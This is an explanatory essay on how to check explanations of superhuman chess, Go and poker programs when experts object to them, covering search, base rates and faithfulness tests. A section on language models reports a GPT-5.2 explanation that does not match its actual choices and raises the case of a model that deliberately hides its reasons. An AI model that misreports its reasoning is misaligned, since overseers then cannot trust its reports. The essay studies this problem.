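# Checking explanations of superhuman policies when human experts would disagree with them

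## What is in dispute when an explanation contradicts the experts

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is superhuman if it reliably does better at its task than the best human experts. Today a policy is usually a trained neural network, with or without a search procedure. Chess and Go programs are the best-known superhuman examples. People want explanations of what these programs do, partly to decide how far to trust them and partly to learn from them. Occasionally, competent experts say that an explanation makes no sense. Checking the explanation then means working out whether the explanation, the program, or the experts are wrong, or possibly none of them.

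*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) includes a chess position that gives an example of such a dispute. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without imitating human games. In the position, it is White's turn. White's queen and rooks, the most powerful pieces, are ready to attack on the kingside (the right half of the board), close to a Black king with little shelter. Most players would continue with Rxh5, using a rook to capture on h5. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, which moves the queen to White's back row, and then moves its pieces to the queenside (the left half).

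The case for Rxh5 is easy to follow. The aim of chess is to trap the enemy king, Black's king is exposed, and White's attackers are already in place. Qc1 relieves the pressure and starts a regrouping so slow that Black has time to repair the position and prepare its defence. By AlphaZero's calculations, though, Qc1 begins the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The disagreement is also about which side is better. The preprint of *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) describes a grandmaster (a holder of the highest title in chess) who chose Rxh5 as White's only way to equalise. So the grandmaster thought White was struggling for equality, while AlphaZero evaluated White as ahead.

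Schut and colleagues call Qc1 the correct approach. They describe the idea behind it, roughly, as manoeuvring pieces dynamically across the whole board, though they warn that such labels oversimplify. Both the claim that Qc1 is correct and the description of the idea need checking. Their study counts an answer as correct when it agrees with AlphaZero's, so that standard is not independent of a dispute between AlphaZero and human experts. The researchers wrote the description themselves because their method produces no text.

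### How a game-playing system arrives at a move

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value estimate. The probabilities are a first guess at which moves are worth playing. (The AlphaZero papers also call these probabilities the policy, using the word in a narrower sense.) The value estimate is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the side to move, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

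The program does not simply play the most probable move. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which explores likely continuations, evaluates where they lead and spends more effort on the promising ones. As Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, sets it out, the search starts from the current position again and again and works its way down a tree of moves and replies. In each position $s$ it takes the move $a$ with the highest total of

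$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value the search has found so far after that move, $P(s,a)$ is the network's initial probability for the move, $N(s)$ counts visits to the position, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the move, and $C(s)$ sets how strongly the search favours moves it has tried less often. At the end of each trip, the network estimates the value of the position reached, and the search updates the average for every move along the way. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

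This can overturn the network's first guess, as in the following example with invented numbers. The network gives Rxh5 a probability of 0.60 and Qc1 only 0.05, $C$ is 1.5, and we ignore all other moves. If Rxh5 keeps returning an average value of 0.10, it gets the first 17 visits. By then the bonus for rarely visited moves has raised Qc1's total to 0.309, just above the 0.306 for Rxh5, so the search tries Qc1. If Qc1 then keeps returning 0.30, it gets about 860 of the first thousand visits, and AlphaZero plays it. An explanation that covers only the network's first guess would miss the reason for the move.

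Players measure strength by Elo rating. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the international chess federation, gives a formula that turns a gap of $D$ rating points into the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

A rating averages over many games, so it is strong evidence of how good a player is but much weaker evidence that any single move is good. Schut et al. looked for unfamiliar ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, rated 75 points apart, preferred different moves. By the Elo formula, a player rated 75 points higher can expect to score about 0.61 points per game. (Schut et al. give 0.68, but that would require a gap of about 130 points.)

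### The forms explanations take

One way to explain Qc1 is with a saliency map, which highlights the inputs that most affected the output, for instance by shading the important squares. Schut and colleagues list several weaknesses of such maps: they can be unfalsifiable, they invite cognitive bias, and they tie one action to its immediate inputs without yielding an idea that applies to other positions. For example, if the map highlights the queen and the Black king, that fits an attack on the king about as well as it fits a decision to call the attack off.

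A concept vector is a direction in the network's internal activations that researchers take to stand for one idea. Schut and colleagues obtained theirs by contrasting lines that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it didn't. The vector has no name, so the researchers show what it might stand for by collecting prototypes, which are positions that strongly exhibit the concept. The Qc1 position is one of these prototypes.

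An explanation can also be a line of play, usually the main line, in which both sides make the moves the engine ranks highest. Chess players normally learn from engines this way. The reader can check the line move by move but has to work out the idea behind it.

Explanations can also be sentences, such as "White regroups on the queenside". Sentences are the easiest form to understand and the furthest removed from the computation, because a person or a language model writes them by interpreting the other material. When experts object to an explanation, the explanation is usually a sentence.

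Another approach replaces the network with a simpler model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree. In the position paper *Domain-Level Explainability*, Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) doubt that a simplified model would meaningfully preserve a superhuman strategy. That seems right for Qc1, which is interesting only as an exception to a rule of thumb.

### Two claims inside one explanation

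The sentence "AlphaZero played Qc1 to regroup on the queenside" contains two claims. One is about the machine, that the regrouping plan led AlphaZero to the move, and the explanation is faithful if this is true. The other is about chess, that regrouping on the queenside makes Qc1 a good move, and the reason is sound if this is true. Either claim can be true without the other, though people tend to accept or reject them together.

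Suppose researchers suppress whatever in the network represents the regrouping plan, and AlphaZero switches to Rxh5. That would be good evidence that the explanation is faithful. But the plan could still fail if Black has a defence that AlphaZero's search never reached, in which case the explanation would accurately describe a mistake.

The opposite case is probably more common, because good moves tend to have several merits. In another position from the study, AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move, Qd2. A grandmaster who had seen AlphaZero's analysis said that the move stops a Black knight from coming to e4, protects f4, and puts the queen on a better square in case White later advances a pawn to b4. All of these may be sound reasons, but the remark does not show which of them, if any, AlphaZero's choice depended on. Finding one of these ideas inside the network would not settle that either,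 since, as Schut notes, a network can encode a concept it does not use.

In arithmetic terms, AlphaZero chooses one line over another because it takes the move with the higher estimated value at each step. Schut and colleagues point out that many conceptual explanations can fit the same arithmetic. The chosen line may increase something useful, such as the activity of the pieces, or avoid something harmful, such as losing a piece. The two lines may also be worth about the same, which makes the choice between them arbitrary. Any reason given for an arbitrary choice will be unfaithful, however good it sounds, so the researchers discarded pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts.

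A decision can also be good when the reason given for it is bad. When Schut and colleagues marked grandmasters' answers to their puzzles, they counted the right move as incorrect if the reasoning behind it was wrong. Experts who dismiss the stated reason for Qc1 may therefore be right about the reason even if Qc1 is the best move on the board.

### The possible verdicts

In the mildest case, the explanation is at fault because it misdescribes the model. Schut and colleagues say their own descriptions may not capture the concepts in full depth. If "regroup on the queenside" has little to do with why AlphaZero chose Qc1, then a grandmaster who calls the idea absurd has refuted the explanation but has not yet shown anything about the policy.

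The policy may also have erred, as superhuman policies sometimes do. The AlphaZero study contains evidence of this. From 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself, Schut collected 3,974 positions in which the two late versions preferred different moves and the stronger version's evaluation depended on which move was chosen. Both versions play better than the best humans. If those differences in evaluation are real, one of the two versions preferred an inferior move in each of these positions.

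Alternatively, the experts may be wrong. The standard example is from Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo surprised both the champion Lee Sedol and the commentators with move 37 in the second game of its match against Lee. AlphaGo won the game, and players still discuss the move. Andrulis and colleagues add a case from the video game Dota 2, where a leading player who had lost to the program OpenAI Five said that players now more or less copy its style. These cases show that expert surprise is a poor guide to whether a move is bad. They don't show that any particular explanation of move 37 is true, and winning a game doesn't prove that every move in it was best.

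Finally, neither side may be wrong, because the two pursue different goals. Schut and colleagues observe that AlphaZero plays as if its opponent will make the best replies, while humans choose moves that are practical against opponents who make mistakes. A human player can exploit an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. AlphaZero trains only against itself, so its value estimates are for games against another AlphaZero.

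In an invented example, move A wins unless the opponent finds one difficult reply, which draws. Move B wins against any reply, but only if the player follows it with forty accurate moves. A perfect player facing a perfect opponent scores 1 with B and ½ with A, so B is better. A human player might estimate that the opponent will miss the difficult reply 70% of the time, and that B will win 60% of the time and draw otherwise. A is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ = 0.85 and B is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.80, so A is better for the human.

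A difference in goals may explain part of the dispute over Qc1, since Rxh5 is the sort of forcing move that sets a human opponent problems. But it can't explain all of it, because the grandmaster in the preprint called Rxh5 the only way to equalise. That is a claim about the position, and it conflicts with AlphaZero's evaluation whoever the opponent is. More than one verdict can also apply to the same case, since a policy can make a bad move and the explanation given for it can also be false.

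### Why expert approval cannot decide between them

Researchers usually check an explanation by asking people who know the field whether it makes sense. This is reasonable because explanations are meant for people, and in most tasks people already know the right answer. For example, if a program labels a photograph "cat" and the highlighted pixels lie on the cat's ears, anyone can see that the explanation makes sense.

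Andrulis and colleagues observe that people commonly think about explainable AI with the implicit assumption that an expert understands the problem perfectly and can easily judge the right action. That assumption doesn't hold for superhuman strategy. They also note that in strategic problems the benefit of a decisive action may appear only much later, with results looking worse in the meantime. Qc1 is a good example, because it visibly relieves the pressure on the Black king at once but takes many moves to show a gain.

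Expert approval can't establish whether an explanation is accurate, because experts will reject it whether it misdescribes the model, accurately reports a real blunder, or contains something they haven't learned yet. They may also reject it because their goals differ from the model's. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) distinguished the move a player should make from the move a human will make, and found that strong chess engines predict human moves poorly. An explanation that matches how experts would play may therefore still misdescribe the model.

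Worse, grading by approval also rewards false explanations in familiar language, which is always available. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts can be read off AlphaZero's network with good accuracy, although it was trained without human games. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network of grandmaster strength and found that its early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, while the deeper layers, which drive its better play, reach only 50–65%. If AlphaZero is similar, an explainer could describe Qc1 in terms that every grandmaster would accept and still miss what decided the move.

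The checks therefore can't rely on the experts' opinion. To find out whether an explanation misdescribes the model, researchers have to intervene on the model and see whether its decision changes as the explanation implies. Three other checks help show who is right about the decision and the reason for it. A deeper search of the disputed position, or an exact solution where one exists, compares the rival moves directly and shows whether the policy or the experts made the error. Where no search is possible, real outcomes can show the same thing if they weren't used to train the model or form the explanation. Outcomes of contests between fallible people can also reveal a difference in goals. Finally, researchers can teach people the disputed idea and test them on new cases. If the pupils then decide better, this can show that the experts had missed something useful, but if they don't, the idea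 may be bad or may have been taught badly.

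## How much weight an expert's objection deserves

When an expert disagrees with a superhuman policy, the objection is evidence, but it can't settle the dispute. Its strength depends on how often the expert and the policy are each wrong.

Suppose each decision has one right option and one wrong one. The policy chooses wrongly in 2% of cases and the expert in 20%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions, the policy makes 20 mistakes, and the expert gets 16 of those 20 right. The expert also gets 196 of the other 980 wrong. The two therefore disagree 212 times, and the expert is right in 16 of those cases, or about 7.5%.

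The policy is probably right even after the expert objects, but the objection raises the chance that it erred from 2% to 7.5%. Rechecking only the 212 disputed decisions would catch 16 of the policy's 20 mistakes.

In general, if the policy errs at rate $p$ and the expert at rate $e$, the expert is right in this share of disagreements:

$$\frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e)+(1-p)e}$$

For an expert who errs 20% of the time, this gives:

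| Policy's error rate | Disagreements in which the expert is right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 2% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |

The expert is equally good in every row. A policy that errs in 2% of all cases may err in 20% of cases of a particular kind, and when the two disagree on those cases, they are equally likely to be right. Judging a single disagreement therefore requires the policy's error rate on that kind of case, because its average strength doesn't settle who is right.

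Chess and Go positions usually offer many more than two moves, so the expert and the policy can choose different wrong ones. If they never chose the same wrong move, they would disagree 216 times in the example above. The policy would be wrong in 20 of those disagreements, but the expert would be right in only 16 of those 20, so proving that the policy erred doesn't prove that the expert's move was best.

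### Shared errors and odd-looking cases

Errors are rarely independent, because hard positions tend to be hard for everyone. Suppose the expert is wrong in 12 of the policy's 20 mistakes instead of 4, with the same overall error rates. Then the expert is right in only 8 of 196 disagreements, about 4%. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because they are both wrong in 1.5% of the cases where they agree, up from 0.5%.

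The errors can also fall in different places, if the expert is good at exactly what the policy is bad at. But even an expert who avoided all 20 of the policy's mistakes would be right in only 20 of 220 disagreements, or 9%, which is the highest share possible with these average error rates. Giving an objection more weight than that requires knowing something about the particular case or objection.

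People also usually pick decisions to dispute because they look odd, so the disputed decisions aren't a random sample. Suppose half of the policy's mistakes look odd, but only 5% of its correct decisions do. Then 10 mistakes and 49 correct decisions look odd, and the policy's error rate among them is 17%. An expert's objection raises the chance of a policy error to 45% only if the expert judges odd-looking decisions as accurately as any others. An expert who objects to everything that looks odd would object to all 59, and the chance of an error would stay at 17%.

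### Error rates on different kinds of decision

Error rates do vary this much within one program. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame positions that an exact solver could solve. With its strong network and a small search, KataGo chose a correct move 98.3% of the time in 126 positions taken from perfectly played endgames. With the same settings, it was correct only 73.6% of the time on 22 published endgame problems.

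The formula above implies that an expert who errs 20% of the time would be right in about 6% of disagreements over the first set and 59% over the second. These figures are rough because the positions offer more than two moves and experts would also err more often on the harder problems. If the expert's error rate on those problems were 40%, the 59% would fall to 35%, which is still several times the figure for the easier set.

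We can sometimes recognise the difficult kind of position in advance. Many of the easier Go positions had between four and ten winning moves, while the problems had only one or two. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024) compared Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods, with databases of exact results. In a five-piece endgame, the program made mistakes much more often in drawn positions than in won ones.

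Most disputes arise in positions that nobody can solve exactly, so there is no measured error rate, but people who work closely with the programs can give a rough guide. In the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's main developer writes that Go programs are strongest in "smooth" positions, where many plausible moves differ slightly in value, and weakest in sharp tactics, where one exact sequence decides the result. Professionals still occasionally out-calculate the top programs in sharp tactics, though the programs are better on average even there. The developer considers it unheard of for a human to outplay them through better long-term judgement.

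A 2026 match fits this description. Shin Jinseo, the world's top Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *Go Lives*, thought Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games but couldn't judge the resulting positions nearly as accurately. This is one person's opinion about three games, and KataGo was playing with some of its handicap features turned down. Still, he and the developer both imply that when a top professional objects to a move, "this loses a group by force" deserves more weight than "this stone is on the wrong line".

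### How move 37 overturned the experts

The objection to AlphaGo's move 37 was that it was on the wrong line. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side nearer the centre. Go players learn to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. David Silver of DeepMind, who was at the match, recalled that players were so shocked they wondered whether the operator had made a mistake.

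*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) adds a new recollection from Marc Lanctot, who helped build AlphaGo and watched the match from DeepMind's London office. His colleague Lucas Baker, who understood both Go and the program, was explaining the match to the room. The move surprised Baker, and he paused before trying to work out why AlphaGo had chosen it. He said he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing and rationalising what AlphaGo's plan might be. So even people who knew how the program worked had to invent reasons for the move after the fact.

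Opinion of the move then reversed. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was just where AlphaGo needed it. Analysis with later engines supports a more moderate view. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's main developer says that a recent version of its network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. He also says that the evaluation hardly changed around move 37, that Lee's reply was fine, and that AlphaGo had other moves about equally good.

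If the later engines are right, the commentators who suspected a mistake were wrong, but the story that one brilliant move won the game is also exaggerated. KataGo's evaluation isn't entirely independent, since the program uses methods derived from AlphaGo's successors and may share some of their errors. KataGo's developer also doubts that anyone can usefully explain the move in words. Professionals who would now consider it have mostly retrained their intuition by practising with programs.

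Poker shows more clearly how experts come to be wrong. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top professionals, sometimes betting around $10,000 when the pot held only $100 or $200. Noam Brown, who led its development, explains that strong players had long ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players, who made them for no good reason. The professionals were probably right about the overbets they had seen, but they had seen few good ones. An expert's error rate on familiar decisions may therefore greatly underestimate their error rate on unfamiliar ones.

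These stories don't show that experts are usually wrong when a machine surprises them. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 anecdotes because they were surprising, and the ones about superhuman play mostly describe strategies that worked. A collection of odd-looking moves that lost would suggest that experts are usually right. Players do find real faults in Go programs.

### What an explanation adds to the expert's judgement

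Perhaps an expert who sees the policy's reasons can judge the decision better than one who sees only the move. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, prove that this depends on what the expert already knows. They define three things:

- The task decision boundary is a function $f$ that gives the right answer for each case.
- The model decision boundary is a function $g$ that gives the model's answer for each case.
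- Model error is 1 where $f$ and $g$ differ and 0 where they agree.

In a dispute everyone can see the model's answer, and the question is whether this case is a model error.

The argument uses a causal diagram, in which arrows show what depends on what. The model's answer depends on the case and on $g$, and an explanation computed from the model depends only on those same two things. Training may have made $g$ resemble $f$, but any connection between the explanation and the right answer still has to pass through the case or $g$. Once both are fixed, no open path connects the explanation to the right answer (this test is called d-separation). The explanation therefore contains no information about the right answer beyond what the model's answer gives.

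An explanation can help people predict what the model will answer. But once they have seen the answer, the explanation can improve their understanding of the task or of the model's errors only if they already have some intuition about the task. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and is sorting texts by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string with sport, but not whether the model is right to do so.

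The proof assumes that nothing else inside the model could improve its answer. This isn't always true of a game program, because a longer search may change its first choice. An explanation based on the longer search could then contain something new, though the reader would still need to know the rules of the game to check it.

Human experts' intuition can make an explanation useful. They may notice that the model relied on something irrelevant or got a relationship backwards, and suspect an error. But Chen and colleagues note that intuition may not always be valid, and give the example of a model for detecting fake reviews of Chicago hotels that treats the word "Chicago" as important. The word is a useful clue because people who invent a review are less likely to mention specific details of a place. Most people would say that a city's name has nothing to do with honesty, and someone who trusted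 that intuition would reject the clue.

Experts can't resolve a dispute by reading the explanation when their own intuition is in doubt. A grandmaster may reject "regroup on the queenside" as a reason for Qc1 because it contradicts what they know about attacking a king, but that judgement is only as reliable as their knowledge is in positions like this one. If they had already rejected the move on the same grounds, rejecting the explanation adds no evidence.

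Chen and colleagues suggest including information about the model's errors in the explanation, for example that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature. The base-rate calculation needs the same kind of number.

They also ran an experiment with 242 people, who guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 after seeing a model's prediction and the feature it supposedly relied on. Participants agreed with the model 54% of the time when the features were labelled as age and education, and 71% of the time when the labels were just A and B, which gave them little to base an intuition on. Among the 70 participants who held the intuitions the researchers expected, agreement was 91% when the explanation fitted those intuitions and 84% when it didn't, although the predictions were the same. The model was synthetic and the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy,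 so it doesn't test the theorem. It does show that people are somewhat more willing to accept the same prediction when the explanation fits their intuitions.

### Verdicts and refutations

Before engines were clearly stronger than humans, the grandmasters who helped top players prepare had to consider whether an engine's assessment was right. According to The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, their main task now is to translate the engine's output into something a human can use. In a 2026 interview with the chess site Lichess, five-time world chess champion Viswanathan Anand said that players can still disagree with engines, but "we have lost the ability to explain why" (quoted in Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026, *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*).

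When an expert objects without giving a reason, the weight of the objection depends entirely on the expert's record on similar cases. "Rxh5 is White's only way to equalise" is an objection of this kind. A concrete refutation would give Black's best reply to Qc1 and the moves that follow, up to the position where White's advantage has gone. Other people can test that line, so its weight depends much less on who proposed it.

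A refutation that survives testing can outweigh a policy's very strong record. Suppose experts find a line that passes checking in 60% of the cases where the policy has erred, and a faulty line passes in 1% of the cases where it hasn't. In 1,000 decisions with 20 policy mistakes, that gives 12 sound refutations and about 10 false ones. The chance that the policy erred is then about 55%, compared with 7.5% in the earlier example, where the expert gave a verdict without a refutation.

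Refutations can also be retested when better tools appear. In the fourth game of the 2016 match, Lee Sedol's move 78 helped him beat AlphaGo. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reported that KataGo, in AlphaGo's place, would have kept a comfortable lead after the move. If that analysis is correct, Lee's move exposed a weakness in how AlphaGo responded, but AlphaGo's position before the move was still good.

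A bad plan is easiest to refute in sharp positions, where a few forced moves decide the outcome. A slow plan like the one that begins with Qc1 may have no short refutation even if it is bad, because the damage would appear gradually over many moves. So an expert's failure to refute it is only weak evidence that the plan is good.

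## Testing whether the explanation is true of the model

Researchers can check whether an explanation describes the model correctly without knowing the right move, so faithfulness is a good thing to check first.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) judges explanations only by their faithfulness, meaning whether they identify what influences the model's answer, even when the model relies on a spurious pattern. Practitioners often don't judge explanations this way. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. On a question that allowed several answers, 44.1% said they had compared the explanations with expert knowledge, and 23.5% said they had either not tested faithfulness or had assumed it.

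Researchers can test faithfulness without relying on experts by using the explanation to predict the model's decisions on new cases, changing the input feature it names, or changing the internal representation it names. Prediction requires only the model's answers, while changing an internal representation requires full access to the network.

### Predicting decisions on new cases

An explanation can be tested by prediction only if it implies something about other cases. "AlphaZero played Qc1 to regroup on the queenside" implies very little. A made-up explanation that implies more is "AlphaZero regroups when its attack has no forcing continuation". A researcher could collect fifty positions that meet this condition and fifty that narrowly miss it, write down the predicted moves, and then run AlphaZero on them. Another strong engine would predict many of AlphaZero's moves without any explanation,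 so only an improvement over that baseline is evidence for the explanation.

People may also fail to use an explanation that is true. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured this with 200 participants. Each participant looked at line graphs and predicted whether an AI would label them A or B. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew its rule. A peak in one short stretch of the graph meant A, and a valley there meant B. Random fluctuations of similar size hid the stretch. The explanation was a coloured band over part of the graph. For one group the band covered the decisive stretch, and for the other groups the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the band lay over that stretch. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards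 they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the decisive stretch | Mean accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People predicted the model clearly less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and results at 70% and 55% did not differ meaningfully. So this kind of test can expose a badly wrong explanation, but it may not show which of two bad explanations is worse. Even with a perfect explanation, many people predicted the model at close to chance. An explanation may therefore be true of the model even if readers can't use it to predict what the model does.

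Accurate predictions are ambiguous as well. In the group with fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers. Twelve of them described the right rule, nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. The nine may have learned to associate the shape under the band with a label without working out the AI's rule, or they may have struggled to put what they had learned into words. Either way, good predictions support the rule the reader used, which may not be the explanation being tested. In a chess dispute, it would be safer to derive each prediction from the wording of the explanation before anyone sees AlphaZero's move.

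Asking people whether they understand the AI is no substitute for testing whether they do. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole barely beat guessing.

### Language models that explain their own answers

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can explain their own answers, and researchers have tested whether these explanations reflect what drove the answers. A common older method plants a hidden cue that points to a particular answer and checks whether a model swayed by the cue mentions it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that this method has fewer and fewer cases to test, because newer models follow such cues less often. They used prediction to test explanations instead.

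In their experiment, a language model answered a question, such as whether a described patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted what it would say about a similar patient, taken from the same real dataset and differing in at most two features. Each made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. Whether the patient actually had heart disease played no part in the score, which was

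$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation delivers. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including leading ones of early 2026, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The explanations improved predictions for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. Results were similar when the predictors saw the model's reasoning trace instead of the explanation it wrote for users. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a comparable before-and-after test in which both people and language models made the predictions. Mayne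 and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving it into four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so that principle can't explain both answers.

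The researchers also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The GPT-5 family, for example, scored 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the outsiders' explanations produced most of the improvement, even though the outsiders had no access to the model's workings. A grandmaster's commentary could similarly help people predict AlphaZero's moves without describing how AlphaZero chose them. A prediction test is therefore much more informative when researchers also run it on rival explanations.

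A low score can result from inconsistency in the model rather than a bad explanation. Models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs, and nobody can predict that perfectly. For Qwen3-32B, the measured NSG was 35.6%, and the highest possible was 77.8%. The tasks also gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results may not apply to a model that deliberately hides them.

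### Changing the input

Prediction compares cases that already exist. Researchers can test a claim about one feature more directly by altering that feature and leaving the rest alone. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the importance of a part $S_j$ of the input $x$ as

$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $x\setminus S_j$ is the input with that part removed or altered. If a model gives a picture a score of 0.9 for "bird", and 0.3 once someone has removed the wings, the wings have an importance of 0.6.

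Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied this approach to saliency maps, which researchers then often used to explain agents that play Atari video games. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used the maps as evidence. Only three of the claims had further experimental support.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A ball that gets through a gap in the wall can destroy the upper rows from behind, and a popular claim among researchers was that agents learned to aim at such gaps. One agent's saliency map did highlight the area around the gap. Atrey and colleagues then moved the whole wall sideways, including the gap. If the agent had learned to recognise gaps, the highlighting should have moved too, but it faded when the gap moved left and grew stronger when it moved right. Because the highlighting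 depended on where the gap was, the map was poor evidence that the agent aimed at gaps, though it may still have done so.

In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the map highlighted the displayed score. The researchers froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent then collected less reward, usually because it died sooner. The size of the drop varied between these changes, but the highlighting barely differed. So the agent's play depended on the score display, which a human player would find absurd, but the map gave almost no indication of how much. The researchers also moved enemies closer to the agent and further away to test whether it paid more attention to nearby ones, and this had almost no effect on the highlighting either.

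Altering a chess position is harder, because one piece usually affects several things. In another position from the AlphaZero study, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. Putting the pawn on h6 from the start would be a poor test of this explanation. The pawn could capture a bishop on g5, so AlphaZero would avoid the move even if the explanation were wrong. Atrey and colleagues call a change that unintentionally alters other relevant things a "fat-hand" intervention. A better test would remove the weakness that the pawn's advance creates while leaving the bishop equally safe, if such a position exists.

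### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

An intervention on the network's internals avoids this difficulty, because the position on the board stays the same. Researchers first have to find the representation that the explanation refers to. Schut and colleagues looked for it by comparing the line that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. For each position along a line, the network produces a list of internal numbers, its activations. Let $z^+_t$ be the activations at step $t$ of the chosen line and $z^-_{t,j}$ those at the same step of rejected line $j$. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

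$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z^+_t \;\ge\; v\cdot z^-_{t,j} \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j$$

The product $v\cdot z$ is the concept's score in a position, so the constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as every rejected line at every step. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The L1 norm $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Minimising it sets most entries to zero, so the concept depends on few activations.

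A vector of all zeros would satisfy the constraints as written, so a working version needs a margin. Suppose a layer had only two activations and the chosen line had to score at least 1 higher than the rejected line. In one comparison the chosen line's activations exceed the rejected line's by (2, −1), and in another by (1, 0.5). The vector with the smallest L1 norm is then (1, 0), which gives margins of 2 and 1 and puts no weight on the second activation.

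The layer that Schut and colleagues used most, layer 19, has 16,384 activations. With so many numbers to choose from, some vector will usually fit a small set of examples by accident. The researchers therefore compared each chosen line with several rejected ones that branched off at different depths, which rules out more accidental fits. They also validated the method on concepts that people had already labelled, finding each vector from 80% of the data and checking the constraints on the other 20%. At layer 19 the constraints held:

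- in about 99% of cases for the presence of particular pieces;
- in 92% for strategic themes from a standard set of test positions;
- in 76% for concepts taken from the evaluation terms of the chess engine Stockfish.

A random vector would satisfy about half of them, so the method does find real regularities. But it is much less reliable for the Stockfish concepts than for the pieces.

The unseen positions were still of the same general kind as those used to find the vectors. Lomasov and colleagues ran a harder test on the chess network they studied, applying concept vectors found in ordinary chess positions to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. For knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight), accuracy fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. Apparently, a vector can capture features of the positions where a concept usually appears, along with the concept itself.

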